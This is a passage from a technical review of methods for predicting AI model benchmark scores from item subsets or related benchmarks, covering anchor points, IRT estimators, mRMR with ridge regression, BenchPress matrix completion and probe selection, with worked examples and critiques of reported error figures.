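Public data contains many near-copies of models. According to Ro and colleagues, Hugging Face hosts over 300,000 text models, most of which derive from a few base models. If a table includes the same model at medium and high reasoning effort, the surrogate can easily predict one row from the other, but this doesn't show that it can predict a new model. Zeng and Papailiopoulos therefore kept one configuration of each model and one version of each benchmark.

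Another solution is to keep related models in the data but put each group entirely in the fitting set or entirely in the test set. Helm, Johnson and Priebe hold out a whole family at a time, such as all the Llama models, and Zhao and colleagues keep training runs that branch from one another together. The right grouping depends on the purpose. A team can fairly test the surrogate with close relatives in the fitting data if it retests its own model after each change, since it will always have such relatives, but not if it wants to predict another developer's next model.

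Gaps in public data aren't random, because popular models and popular benchmarks have far more scores than the rest, as Zeng and Papailiopoulos note. About four fifths of the scores in their data come from the models' own developers. Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, examined a community collection of 165 models and 36 benchmarks. Only 15% of the possible model-benchmark pairs had results, and 59% of model pairs had no benchmark in common.

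Suppose three models would score 40, 60 and 80 on a benchmark, but the weakest model's developer doesn't publish its result. The column mean is then 70 instead of 60, which pushes the prediction for the missing model upwards. Hiding some published scores and predicting them wouldn't reveal this bias, because the low scores were never published and so can't be used in the test.

Standard methods for filling gaps come with guarantees only when the gaps are random. In tests by Chin and colleagues on mobile-health and film-rating data, a method that truncates the SVD did clearly worse than averaging the most similar rows or columns, although Soft-Impute, another SVD-based method, did about as well. A team that does its own few dozen runs can avoid the problem by testing every source model on the same items.

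### A checklist for the data

- **Record the full configuration of every run.** Changing the test software alone can shift a score by more than five points, and the surrogate would mistake that for a difference between models.
- **Use the same items for every source model.** The ordinary SVD needs a complete table, and filling gaps adds assumptions that are hard to check.
- **Vary the source runs in the ways the targets will vary.** The surrogate can't predict a pattern that no source run shows.
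- **Count model families as well as runs.** Thirty variants of three base models contain little information about a fourth.
- **Repeat a few runs.** Without repeats, there is no way to tell a poor surrogate from unpredictable results.
- **Mark crashes and missing results separately from failures.** A zero for a run that never finished looks like a lack of ability.
- **Keep the item results and the full outputs.** Averages can't be split back into items, and text features require the text.
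- **Save the column means, scales and clipping points.** Converting predictions back into scores requires all three.

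## Predicting a benchmark score from a subset of its items

Once we have a complete table of results from the source models, the easiest thing to predict is a target model's average score on the same benchmark. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, divide the task into two stages:

1. Choose n of the benchmark's N items.
2. Learn a function that takes a model's results on those n items and predicts its average over all N.

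Both stages use the source models' results. The target model then runs only the n chosen items, which serve as its probes. Every target model gets the same probes, so a team can prepare the subset once and reuse it for each new version of its model.

Most current methods build on *Anchor Points* by Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2023) and *tinyBenchmarks* by Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024). Researchers still use both as baselines, although newer methods outperform them.

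### Choosing the items

Random sampling, the baseline described earlier, is the simplest way to choose items. Maia Polo and colleagues also tried drawing equal numbers of items from each subject in a benchmark, so that every subject is included.

Clustering is meant to avoid running items that give the same information. Vivek and colleagues noticed that for many pairs of items, the models confident of the right answer to one are also confident of the right answer to the other. They take the logit of each source model's confidence and calculate the correlation between every pair of items across the models. They then choose n "anchor points" so that every other item correlates as strongly as possible with one of them. Each anchor represents the cluster of items that correlate most strongly with it.

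Anchor points chosen with only 10 source models ranked 77 other models more accurately than random items did. Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order. Averaged over six language tasks and subsets of 1 to 30 items, it was 0.61 for anchor points and 0.53 for random items. The advantage shrinks with more items, and Vivek and colleagues warn that larger anchor sets can do worse than random ones.

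Confidence data is often unavailable, so Maia Polo and colleagues cluster the items by which source models got them right. With 100 items per dataset, their best methods had an average error of about two percentage points. They had results from a hundred or more models for most benchmarks, but only 30 for HELM, a collection of ten tests, and about 27 of those served as source models in each round. The error on HELM was still within about 2%, though the subset contained 1,000 items and the target was a model's average win rate against the others.

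*DISCO* (Rubinstein, Raible and colleagues, 2025) chooses the items on which the source models disagree most. It measures disagreement on an item by taking the highest probability that any source model gives each answer option and adding these up. If one model gives options A and B probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the sum is 1.8. If both models give 0.9 and 0.1, the sum is 1.0, the minimum. Two models that choose different wrong answers also count as disagreeing, although a table that records only whether each answer is right would show them as identical. The method needs a fixed list of answer options, so it doesn't apply directly to translation or other open-ended writing.

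All these methods except random sampling need source results. *Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) instead chooses items by their content. GPT-4o rates each item from 0 to 5 on 16 demands, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of the social sciences. The method compresses the ratings to three numbers per item, clusters the items and runs the target model on the item nearest the centre of each cluster. It also fits 16 logistic regressions relating the target model's successes to the ratings, and blends their estimate with the one from the clusters.

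Scales++ had an average error of 2.9 points using 143 items, 0.5% of a six-benchmark leaderboard. Bean and colleagues say this is 63% lower than with random selection, which implies that random selection had an error of almost 8 points. That is suspiciously high, because the average error of a random sample is about 0.8 standard errors, which for 143 items is at most 0.8 × √(0.25/143), or 3.3 points. In another of their tests, random selection still had an error of 8.1 points with 2% of the items, when it should have been below 2. Their baseline probably has a bias as well as sampling error, perhaps because the six benchmarks differ greatly in size. Scales++ therefore seems only slightly better than a properly weighted random sample.

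Its main advantage is that it works for a new benchmark that no model has run. Bean and colleagues report an 18-fold reduction in preparation, because 16 ratings per item replace about 300 source runs. Compared with 30 source runs, the reduction is less than twofold.

### Items that are informative and different

Bowyer and colleagues choose items with mRMR, short for "minimum redundancy maximum relevance", an established method for selecting the inputs to a regression. It uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For two items with results X and X′ it is

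I(X, X′) = Σ p(x, x′) log[p(x, x′) / (p(x)p(x′))]

where the sum covers the four combinations of right and wrong, and the probabilities are shares of the source models. If half the models pass each item and they are the same models, the mutual information is 1 bit (using logarithms to base 2). If passing one item makes no difference to the chance of passing the other, it is 0.

The first item chosen is the one with the highest mutual information with Y, the source models' full scores. After that, mRMR repeatedly adds the item with the highest value of

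I(X_i, Y) / average of I(X_i, X_j) over the items j already chosen

The numerator is the item's relevance and the denominator is its redundancy. An item that separates strong models from weak ones well still gets a low value if the subset already contains several items that separate them the same way. Bowyer and colleagues found that ignoring redundancy tended to make predictions worse.

mRMR mostly picks items of medium difficulty, whereas clustering picks a mixture that resembles the whole benchmark. A model's average on mRMR's items is therefore not an estimate of its full score, and the second stage has to convert one into the other.

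### From results to a score

The simplest way to estimate the benchmark score from a clustered subset is to take a weighted mean of the results on its anchor points. If an anchor point's cluster contains 4% of the benchmark's items, the result on that anchor point gets a weight of 0.04.

Item response theory, which testing organisations developed for human exams, gives a probability for every item. In the version that Maia Polo and colleagues use, the probability that model m answers item i correctly is

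p = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_i·θ_m + β_i))

The abilities θ_m are one or more numbers describing the model, α_i measures how strongly the item depends on each ability, and a larger β_i makes the item harder. If there is a single ability and the item has α = 1 and β = 0, a model with θ = 1 has a 73% chance of success. If β rises to 2, the chance falls to 27%.

We first estimate the item parameters from the source models' results. For a target model, we hold these fixed and find the abilities that make its probe results most likely, which amounts to a logistic regression. The formula then gives the probability of a correct answer on each item the model didn't run. The p-IRT estimator adds these probabilities to the number of correct probes and divides by N.

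Suppose a model passes 70 of 100 randomly chosen items from a benchmark of 1,000 items, and the formula gives an average pass probability of 0.66 for the other 900. The p-IRT estimate is (70 + 900 × 0.66)/1,000, or 66.4%.

If the formula describes the items badly, p-IRT will be biased however many source models there are. The gp-IRT estimator therefore blends it with the subset's mean:

gp-IRT = λ × (subset mean) + (1 − λ) × (p-IRT)

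λ = b² / (b² + σ²/n)

σ² is the variance of a single item's result, and b is the typical error of the item-response predictions. Maia Polo and colleagues estimate b by fitting the formula to half the source models and testing it on the rest. For clustered subsets they divide σ² by four, because the weighted mean should vary less than the mean of a random subset. In the example, if σ² is 0.2 and b is 0.03, λ is 0.0009/(0.0009 + 0.002), or 0.31. The blended estimate is 0.31 × 70% + 0.69 × 66.4%, or about 67.5%.

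### A prediction by ridge regression

Ridge regression skips the individual items and predicts the full score directly. It gives each probe a weight and chooses the weights w and a constant w₀ that minimise

Σ_m (y_m − w₀ − x_m·w)² + λ‖w‖²

where x_m holds source model m's results on the probes and y_m is its full score. (This λ is unrelated to the one in gp-IRT.) The penalty on large weights is necessary because there are usually more probes than source models. Many sets of weights would then fit the source scores perfectly, and most would predict new models badly.

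Take four source models and two probes:

| | Probe 1 | Probe 2 | Full score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Model B | 1 | 0 | 52 |
| Model C | 0 | 1 | 60 |
| Model D | 1 | 1 | 76 |

We first subtract the column means. The probe results become −0.5 or +0.5, and the full scores, whose mean is 57, become −17, −5, 3 and 19.

Next we multiply each probe's column by the score column and add up the products. This gives 8.5 − 2.5 − 1.5 + 9.5 = 14 for probe 1 and 8.5 + 2.5 + 1.5 + 9.5 = 22 for probe 2. The squares in each probe column add up to 1, and the two columns are uncorrelated, so the weights are 14/(1 + λ) and 22/(1 + λ), or 7 and 11 when λ = 1.

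A target model fails probe 1 and passes probe 2. Its predicted score is

57 − 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 11 = 59

The target model's average on the probes is 50%. Ridge regression predicts a higher score because, among the source models, passing probe 2 was associated with a larger increase in score than passing probe 1. With no penalty, the weights would be 14 and 22 and the prediction would be 61. The penalty pulls the prediction towards the source models' mean of 57. Bowyer and colleagues leave out one source model at a time and choose the λ that best predicts the scores of the models left out.

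The example also shows what a single weight per probe can't express. Compared with model A, passing probe 1 alone adds 12 points and passing probe 2 alone adds 20, but passing both adds 36. Quadratic kernel ridge regression can give the extra four points to the combination. It measures the similarity of two models by

κ(x, x′) = (x·x′ + 1)²

where x·x′ is the number of probes that both models pass. Expanding the square produces a term for every pair of probes. With 117 probes there are 6,786 pairs, but we never need to calculate their weights separately. If K is the table of similarities among the source models and k lists the target's similarities to them, the prediction is

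k^T (K + λI)⁻¹ y

This has the same form as the Gaussian process mean in the emulator section, with λ as the noise in the training data. With 30 source models, it requires solving for only 30 numbers. Bowyer and colleagues also tried cubic and quartic versions, which did worse, probably because they overfit.

DISCO's second stage uses a model's answer probabilities as well as whether its answers are right. Rubinstein and colleagues concatenate the probabilities for the 100 chosen items, compress the resulting 3,100 numbers with principal component analysis (the SVD of a centred table) and give the coefficients to a random forest. Without the compression, the correlation between predicted and true rankings fell from 0.987 to 0.918.

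### Which of these methods are low-rank surrogates

p-IRT is a low-rank surrogate in the strict sense, because it fills in the target model's whole row from a few coefficients. The logit of its probability that model m answers item i correctly is α_i·θ_m − β_i. In a table of these logits, the α_i give the components, the abilities in θ_m are the model's coefficients, and −β_i is an item offset that replaces the column mean. With d abilities, the surrogate has rank d. The main difference from the SVD is that p-IRT works with logits of probabilities.

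The best rank depends on the number of source models. With 15 to 50 source models, Bowyer and colleagues usually got the best results with one ability, although five abilities gave better rankings in some settings.

gp-IRT is only partly a low-rank surrogate because its second estimate comes from the subset mean. DISCO compresses its inputs with the same mathematics but predicts only the total. The weighted mean and ridge regression don't estimate components, but they rely on the same correlations between items. Vivek and colleagues give some evidence that these correlations have a simple structure. They approximated tables of confidence for 87 combinations of models and prompts with ranks of only 2 to 7, and the average error per cell was 0.08 to 0.10.

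Ridge regression is nevertheless closely related to truncation. If we write the centred probe table in terms of its SVD, ridge regression multiplies the ordinary least-squares weight along each component by

s² / (s² + λ)

where s is the singular value. With λ = 1, a component with s² = 9 keeps 90% of its weight, and one with s² = 0.25 keeps 20%. Truncation would keep the first entirely and drop the second. (In the worked example both components had s² = 1, which is why the penalty halved the weights.)

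A regression that predicts the total score directly doesn't have to model patterns that cancel out in the average, but it doesn't predict which unmeasured items a target model will fail.

### Results with 30 source models

Bowyer and colleagues use 15, 30 or 50 source models in their main experiments, which makes their results unusually relevant here. They took right-or-wrong results from two public leaderboards, one with 448 models and seven benchmarks and the other with about 80 models and six benchmarks. They chose subsets of 5, 10 and 15% of the items and repeated the experiments with five random splits of the models.

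The following results are for the larger leaderboard, with 30 source models and 10% of the items. Errors are in percentage points, averaged over the seven benchmarks with less weight on those where scores vary widely. Spearman's ρ is the correlation between the true and predicted rankings.

| Items chosen by | Score predicted by | Mean absolute error | Root-mean-square error | Kendall's τ | Spearman's ρ |
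|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Plain average | 2.80 | 3.54 | 0.770 | 0.886 |
| Clustering (Anchor Points) | Weighted mean | 3.77 | 4.88 | 0.744 | 0.871 |
| Clustering on item-response parameters | gp-IRT | 1.85 | 2.35 | 0.796 | 0.920 |
| Random search | Ridge regression | 1.93 | 2.48 | 0.776 | 0.906 |
| Random search | Quadratic kernel ridge | 1.86 | 2.31 | 0.800 | 0.922 |
| mRMR | Ridge regression | 1.79 | 2.22 | 0.823 | 0.943 |
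| mRMR | Quadratic kernel ridge | 1.54 | 1.93 | 0.835 | 0.951 |

mRMR with quadratic kernel ridge has the lowest error, 45% below that of the random average. Since the error of a random sample falls slowly as it grows, matching this would take about 27% of the items instead of 10%. The improvement in ranking is smaller. A τ of 0.835 means that 8% of model pairs are in the wrong order, compared with 11.5% for the random average. An average miss of 1.5 points is also still too large to separate two models whose scores differ by one point.

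The weighted mean of anchor points was less accurate than an average over randomly chosen items. One likely reason is that it exaggerates cluster scores. If a source model passes 70% of the items in a cluster, it probably passes the item nearest the centre, and the weighted mean then credits it with passing the entire cluster. The errors on the source models fit this explanation. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the weighted mean had a root-mean-square error of 8.1 points even for these models, whose results were used to choose the items, compared with 4.0 for random sampling. Using kernel ridge regression to predict scores from the same anchor points improved the results considerably.

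The random search draws 10,000 subsets of items, fits a ridge regression for each one on three quarters of the source models, and keeps the subset that best predicts the scores of the remaining quarter. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt proposed it as a strong baseline in their comparison of 11 methods. With 30 source models, though, the search compares the 10,000 subsets on only seven or eight models, so luck has a large effect on which subset it keeps.

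For ranking, the choice of items matters more than the regression. Bowyer and colleagues applied different predictors to the same subsets and pooled the results over benchmarks and splits. On mRMR's items, a plain average gave a τ of 0.825, ridge regression 0.809 and quadratic kernel ridge 0.822. On items from the random search, the same predictors gave 0.760, 0.757 and 0.779, respectively. A team that only wants to rank its models could therefore run mRMR's items and compare the averages, without fitting a regression.

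Replacing quadratic kernel ridge with a random forest made the predictions worse, and so did predicting the logit of the full score. Choosing items for their relevance to the first component's coefficient, rather than to the average score, didn't help.

The task was easier in these experiments than it would be in practice. Bowyer and colleagues already had every model's full score, and they used those scores to spread the source models evenly over the range. Most target models also had relatives among the source models. The subsets weren't always small, since 10% of ARC's 1,172 items is 117. In tests with subsets fixed at 50, 100 or 250 items, regression's advantage over gp-IRT and anchor points shrank as the number of items grew relative to the number of source models.

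A method's fit to the source models is a poor guide to its accuracy on new models. On ARC, quadratic kernel ridge had a root-mean-square error of 0.6 points on the source models, about a third of its typical error on new ones. Its predictions were slightly too high for the weakest models and too low for the strongest, as expected from a method that pulls estimates towards the mean. The same study's tests on stronger models and new model families, described later, show how much this can matter.

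### Why 15 source models are too few for mRMR

Bowyer and colleagues found that mRMR with quadratic kernel ridge was the best method with 30 or 50 source models but performed poorly with 15. With 15 source models, gp-IRT had the lowest errors, although its rankings were less reliable because the items it selected varied so much from one split to the next.

Chance is part of the explanation. Suppose that seven of 15 source models pass an item for reasons unrelated to general ability. The probability that those seven are the best seven is one in 6,435. A benchmark with thousands of such items could easily contain one that appears to separate strong models from weak ones perfectly. With 30 source models, 15 of which pass, the probability is one in 155 million.

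Their relevance estimator makes the problem worse. For each source model, it takes the models with the same result on the item and finds the five closest in full score. It then counts all the models, whether they passed or failed the item, that are at least as close as the fifth. If models that pass the item tend to have high scores, few models with the opposite result will be that close. The estimator needs at least six models that passed the item and six that failed it, and otherwise returns zero. With 15 source models, only items that six to nine of them pass can get a nonzero estimate. With 30, the range is six to 24. Five neighbours worked best overall in their tests, and using fewer would admit more items but make the estimates noisier.

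A broad subset is safer when the data can't identify the best items. Even if its clusters are partly noise, it still contains easy, medium and hard items in roughly the right proportions, so its average is a reasonable first estimate. With mRMR's medium-difficulty items, the estimate depends entirely on a regression fitted to 15 scores.

DISCO needs even more source models. With 382 of them and 100 MMLU items, Rubinstein and colleagues reported an average error of 1.07 points and a rank correlation of 0.987. Averaging 100 random items gave an error of 3.45 points and a rank correlation of 0.916. Most of the improvement came from DISCO's predictor, which cut the error to 1.81 points even with random items. But with 30 source models, DISCO's rank correlation was only 0.844, worse than the random average's, and it rose to 0.969 with 100 source models.

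DISCO also takes a lot of compute to set up if nobody has published the source models' outputs. Rubinstein and colleagues estimate that running 385 source models on MMLU takes 3,284 GPU-hours and that the method saves compute only after 389 evaluations.

### Continuous scores and repeated attempts

Many items are graded on a scale rather than marked right or wrong. Bowyer and colleagues tested two sets of document summaries, scored by measures such as overlap with a reference summary, using 16, 32 or 52 source runs. With 32 source runs, mRMR did no better overall than the random search, though it tended to do better than gp-IRT and anchor points, especially for ranking. Ordinary ridge regression beat the quadratic version. Bowyer and colleagues suggest that a graded result already contains the fine detail that right-or-wrong results reveal only when combined.

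The source runs in this test were less varied than runs from separate models would be, because each model ran at four temperatures. A set of 32 runs could come from only eight models.

They also tested coding benchmarks, where the score is often pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Ten models each made 128 attempts per question at up to three temperatures, and the researchers used 5, 10 or 15 of these runs as source runs. They chose the items using pass@1, then predicted the full scores for values of k from 1 to 64. With 5% of the items, anchor points and mRMR did clearly better than the other methods, but only when the researchers used ridge regression to make the predictions. With 10% or 15%, anchor points did best.

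A representative subset does well here because an item's difficulty depends on k. A question that a model solves on half its attempts is very informative at k = 1, but at k = 64 that model and most others almost always solve it at least once, so it no longer distinguishes them. If the model solves a harder question on only 2% of attempts, it still has a 73% chance of solving it at least once in 64. mRMR passes over many of these harder questions when it chooses items by their results at k = 1, while clustering keeps some of them.

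## Predicting scores on benchmarks that were not run

The methods in the previous section all require the target model to run part of the benchmark whose score they predict. If scores on different benchmarks are closely related, a team could skip some benchmarks and predict their scores from the ones it has run. Zeng and Papailiopoulos built a surrogate called BenchPress to do this. It uses published scores for whole benchmarks, so it needs neither item results nor new source runs.

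### Collecting the scores

Zeng and Papailiopoulos began with the launch posts, technical reports and model cards of a few recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They added every competing model that these documents mentioned, then searched those models' documents for more, repeating this until no new models appeared. They filled some of the gaps from public leaderboards. By May 2026 they had 4,493 scores for 188 models and 316 benchmarks, which covers only 7.6% of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

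After merging variants, they kept only models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least eight. This left the score matrix described earlier, with 84 models, 133 benchmarks and 2,604 known scores. Agent tasks, mathematics and coding account for 70 of the 133 benchmarks.

### The evidence for two components

To choose a rank, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid some of the known scores and predicted them with Soft-Impute. This method fills the gaps with initial guesses, computes a truncated SVD of the filled table, replaces the guesses with the SVD's values, and repeats until the values stop changing. The median percentage error on the hidden scores was lowest at rank two, for both raw scores and logits.

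Many models have close relatives in the table, so they repeated the test with the components fitted only to the older models. They then predicted scores for each of the newest 17 models separately, using two thirds of its known scores. Two components were still best for logits. For raw scores, one, two and three components did about equally well.

For their other evidence, they computed the SVD of each of the largest complete sub-tables they could find in the matrix.

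| Benchmarks | Models with scores on all of them | Variance explained by one component | Variance explained by two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42 | 90.4% | 97.6% |
| 7 | 11 | 78.2% | 91.2% |
| 10 | 7 | 86.5% | 95.0% |
| 13 | 6 | 89.6% | 95.9% |

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because none of the sub-tables has both many models and many benchmarks. The one with 42 models has only four benchmarks, so two components would explain at least half of its variance whatever the scores were. The others have six to 11 models, which, as we saw with the smallest one, is too few to tell how many patterns a larger set would have.

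Larger tables can need more components. Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, counted the components needed to explain 90% of the variance in three other tables of scores. Two were enough for 5,452 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, but 263 text-embedding models on 56 tasks needed six, and 118 models on 114 benchmarks pooled from nine leaderboards needed eight. BenchPress's rank is therefore probably two because 2,604 scattered scores are too few to estimate more components, not because models differ in only two ways.

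### What the components measure

The first component tracks general capability. Frontier models have the highest coefficients on it, and small or old models have the lowest. The component's entries for the 133 benchmarks range from 0.042 to 0.097, and they would all be 0.087 if every benchmark counted equally. Zeng and Papailiopoulos computed the component from the completed matrix, in which more than three quarters of the cells are predictions, so they also checked it against the known scores alone. Models with higher coefficients tended to score higher on 131 of the 133 benchmarks.

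The second component contrasts long-context and coding tests with web-search tasks and competition mathematics. It doesn't rank models by strength, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet have higher coefficients than GPT-5.5. Zeng and Papailiopoulos interpret it as a difference between domains. It may also partly reflect which generation of models has scores on which tests, because developers of new models often report different benchmarks from those used for older ones. Two recent mathematics contests, AIME 2026 and HMMT February 2026, are at one end of the component, and older coding tests such as MBPP+ and BigCodeBench are at the other.

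### The algorithm

1. Convert percentage scores to logits, as described earlier.
2. Standardise each benchmark's known scores.
3. Fit the formula below to the known cells and use it to predict the empty ones.
4. Reverse the standardisation and then the logit.

The formula for model m on benchmark b is

x̂_mb = g + a_m + d_b + u_m·v_b

Here g is the average of all the known standardised scores, a_m is how far model m's average is above g, and d_b is the same for benchmark b. The last term is the rank-2 part. It multiplies the model's two coefficients, u_m, by the benchmark's entries in the two components, v_b, and adds the products. BenchPress chooses the u_m and v_b that minimise

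Σ (x_mb − g − a_m − d_b − u_m·v_b)² + λ(Σ_m ‖u_m‖² + Σ_b ‖v_b‖²)

where the first sum covers only the known cells and λ is 0.1.

Alternating least squares can solve this problem, but the ordinary SVD can't because it needs a complete table. The method starts with random values for the v_b, holds them fixed, and finds each model's u_m with a small ridge regression on the benchmarks where that model has a score. (This is the earlier calculation of coefficients from probes, with a penalty added.) It then holds the u_m fixed, solves for the v_b in the same way, and continues to alternate. The result depends on the random starting values, so BenchPress averages the results from ten random starts.

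Suppose a model's known scores average 0.5 standard deviations above the column means, and the rank-2 term adds 0.25 for one benchmark. The standardised prediction is then 0.75. If that benchmark's logits have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.8, the predicted logit is 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1.0, which converts to a score of 73%.

Step 2 gives every column a mean of zero, so two of the four terms, g and d_b, are zero, and each prediction is the model's own average plus the rank-2 correction. A model's average acts as the coefficient of an extra component with equal entries for every benchmark, so the predictions can have a rank of up to three on the standardised scale.

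The average also depends on which benchmarks a model has run. A strong model may score well above the mean on an old benchmark that weak models have also run, but close to the mean on a new one that only strong models have run. The rank-2 term has to correct for this as well as for real differences in ability.

### Accuracy with half the scores hidden

Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid a random half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the other half and the rest of the matrix. Over about 20,000 predictions, the median error was 4.6 points, compared with 10.0 for the column means (computed on logits). They tried 12 prediction methods, each with seven score transforms. The table shows the main results with the logit transform. Errors are percentages of the true score, so predicting 55 when the truth is 50 counts as 10%.

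| Method | Median percentage error | Hidden scores it could predict |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on similar models | 7.8% | 72% |
| BenchPress | 7.8% | 100% |
| Regression on related benchmarks | 8.0% | 79% |
| Soft-Impute, rank 2 | 8.5% | 100% |
| Average of the most similar models | 9.4% | 100% |
| Small neural network | 9.7% | 100% |
| Column mean, adjusted for the model's overall strength | 11.8% | 100% |
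| Column mean | 15.6% | 100% |

BenchPress's main advantage over the regressions is that it can fill every cell, whereas the regressions leave gaps where too few models or benchmarks overlap. The logit transform helps only a little, since the same algorithm had an 8.3% error on raw scores.

The neural network has a hidden layer of 32 nodes and takes a model's whole row as input, with zeros for missing scores. It has at least 8,500 weights to learn from fewer than 2,604 scores, whereas BenchPress's rank-2 term has 434 numbers. The training objective also suits the task poorly, because the network is trained to reproduce the scores in its input, not to predict hidden ones. The result is thus weak evidence against neural networks in general.

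The median also hides a long tail. Half the predictions miss by more than 4.6 points, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the median because a few large misses would dominate the mean. (BenchPress also estimates how reliable each prediction is, which the next section but one covers.)

The method also works on other collections of scores. On 83 models and 207 benchmarks from the HELM leaderboard, its median error was 2.9 points, compared with 4.1 for predicting each benchmark's median. On a community collection of 653 models and 498 benchmarks, its median error was also 2.9 points, compared with 7.0 for the benchmark medians. How full the matrix is matters more than its size. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept only the best-covered part of their matrix, 53 models and 53 benchmarks with almost half the cells filled, the error fell from 4.6 to 3.8 points.

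### Comparison with a language model's guesses

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also asked GPT-5.5 to predict the hidden scores. The prompt for each score contained the target model's known scores and the results of the five models whose scores correlated most strongly with them. GPT-5.5's median error was 3.5 points when the prompt named the models and benchmarks, and 4.7 points, about the same as BenchPress's, when it used neutral labels.

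The names therefore reduce the error by more than a point, but it isn't clear why. They may help GPT-5.5 identify benchmarks that test similar skills, or they may help it reproduce published scores from its training data. Only the first would help with a new model, so the error for an unreleased model is probably between 3.5 and 4.7 points. BenchPress can't use the names, but it fills the whole table in one fit, whereas each GPT-5.5 prediction requires paid generation.

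### Ranking models

Teams often need to know only which of two models is better. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested whether predictions could identify the better model when comparing two models on the same benchmark with at least one score hidden.

| Minimum true difference between the models | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| None (ties excluded) | 83.8% |
| 1 point | 86.3% |
| 2 points | 88.0% |
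| 5 points | 92.1% |

Much of this accuracy comes from general capability. In a separate test, BenchPress used each target model's score on only one benchmark, the graduate-level science test GPQA Diamond. It still correctly ranked 78.9% of pairs whose scores differed by at least five points, although that figure includes comparisons on GPQA Diamond itself, which are always correct.

### Five probes, and errors that count as zero

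To find a good set of benchmarks to run on a new model, Zeng and Papailiopoulos added one benchmark at a time, always choosing the one that most reduced the error over the whole matrix. The first five were GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions), the rating from the programming-contest site Codeforces, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and ARC-AGI-1 (abstract visual puzzles). With these as probes, the median error was 3.93 points. When they limited the search to 25 low-cost benchmarks, they got GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, MATH-500, AIME 2026 and a code-editing test called Aider Polyglot, with a median error of 4.55 points.

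The 3.93-point error is surprisingly low, because BenchPress has at most five known scores for the target model here. In the earlier test it had about 15 for a typical target model and missed by 4.6 points. One reason for the lower error is that the other models keep all their scores in this test, which gives BenchPress more data. But the figure also has two problems.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the probes using the same scores they used to measure the error. Choosing the best of many possible probe sets favours one that happens to suit these 84 models, and they warn against treating the resulting error as an estimate for new models. A fair test would choose the probes using some of the models and measure the error on the others.

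The second is that the median includes the probes themselves, each with an error of zero. Take a model with 31 known scores, the average in this matrix, and suppose that five of them are probes. The five zeros come first when the errors are sorted, so the median, the 16th value, is only the 11th smallest of the 26 real prediction errors. Without the zeros, the median would lie between the 13th and 14th. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, the zeros make a true median of 5.0 points look like 3.9. The actual distortion is probably smaller, because many models lack scores on some of the five probes.

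The distortion grows quickly with the number of probes. If 10 of 25 scores are measured and count as zero errors, the median of all 25 is the 13th smallest value, which is the 3rd smallest of the 15 real errors. The correct median is the 8th smallest of those 15. If the errors follow a bell curve, the reported figure is about 30% of the true one. The test of BenchPress on newly released models, covered later, counts measured scores in the same way, and one of its models has exactly 25 scores.

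Counting the zero errors on measured scores makes sense for judging a completed scorecard, which includes those scores. But a team can't use the resulting error to judge how far to trust a prediction. Counting the zeros also makes the search favour probes that many models have run, because these contribute more zeros, even if they are little help in predicting the other benchmarks.

### Choosing probes by what they predict

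Smola tested the choice of probes on models that had played no part in it. His predictor is simpler than BenchPress. It estimates the table R of correlations between benchmarks from the source models and predicts the target's other scores as

ẑ_U = R_UA (R_AA + 0.01 I)⁻¹ z_A

where z_A holds the target's standardised scores on the probes A, and U stands for the other benchmarks. This has the same form as the Gaussian process mean. With one probe, a target that is two standard deviations above average on it gets a prediction of about 1.6 on a benchmark whose correlation with the probe is 0.8.

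An earlier version of the paper recommended choosing the probes that have the most mutual information with the remaining benchmarks. Smola has since withdrawn that advice. The original comparison was with another method whose first choice was an exact tie that rounding errors decided.

Mutual information also has a more basic flaw here. Its first choice is the benchmark that the others jointly predict best, but that benchmark may be a poor predictor of the others. In the data pooled from nine leaderboards, it usually chose the chat benchmark Arena-Hard-Auto. According to the estimated correlations, the other benchmarks explain 95% of the variance in its scores. Used as the only probe, however, it predicted the other benchmarks with an R² of just 0.17, compared with 0.53 for MMLU's astronomy questions. (The mRMR method in the previous section avoids this problem because it measures an item's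 information about the score to be predicted.)

Smola now recommends "facility location", a method named after the problem of placing a few warehouses so that every customer is close to one. It chooses the probes that maximise

Σ_j max_{i in A} max(R_ij, 0)

so each benchmark j counts according to its correlation with its best single probe. Suppose three benchmarks have correlations of 0.9 with one another and 0.1 with a fourth. Choosing one of the three first gives 1 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1 = 2.9. Adding another of the three would then raise the total by only 0.1, while adding the fourth raises it by 0.9.

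The following table gives the R² on held-out models with five probes.

| Score matrix | Facility location | Mutual information | Random probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU subjects | 0.919 | 0.906 | 0.890 |
| Text-embedding tasks | 0.767 | 0.767 | 0.744 |
| Nine pooled leaderboards | 0.614 | 0.465 | 0.563 |
| Earlier BenchPress matrix | 0.053 | −0.059 | 0.120 |

On the BenchPress matrix, which then had 83 models and 49 benchmarks, no method of choosing probes was significantly better than random choice, and all the predictions were close to useless. Smola attributes this to unreliable correlation estimates, because too few pairs of benchmarks have enough models in common. Of his methods, explained variance is the closest to the search that Zeng and Papailiopoulos used. It chooses the probes that would give the highest R² if the estimated correlations were exact. On this matrix, the expected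 R² was 0.76, but the actual R² on new models was −0.09. On MMLU, where the table has thousands of models and no gaps, the expected R² was 0.921 and the actual R² was 0.920.

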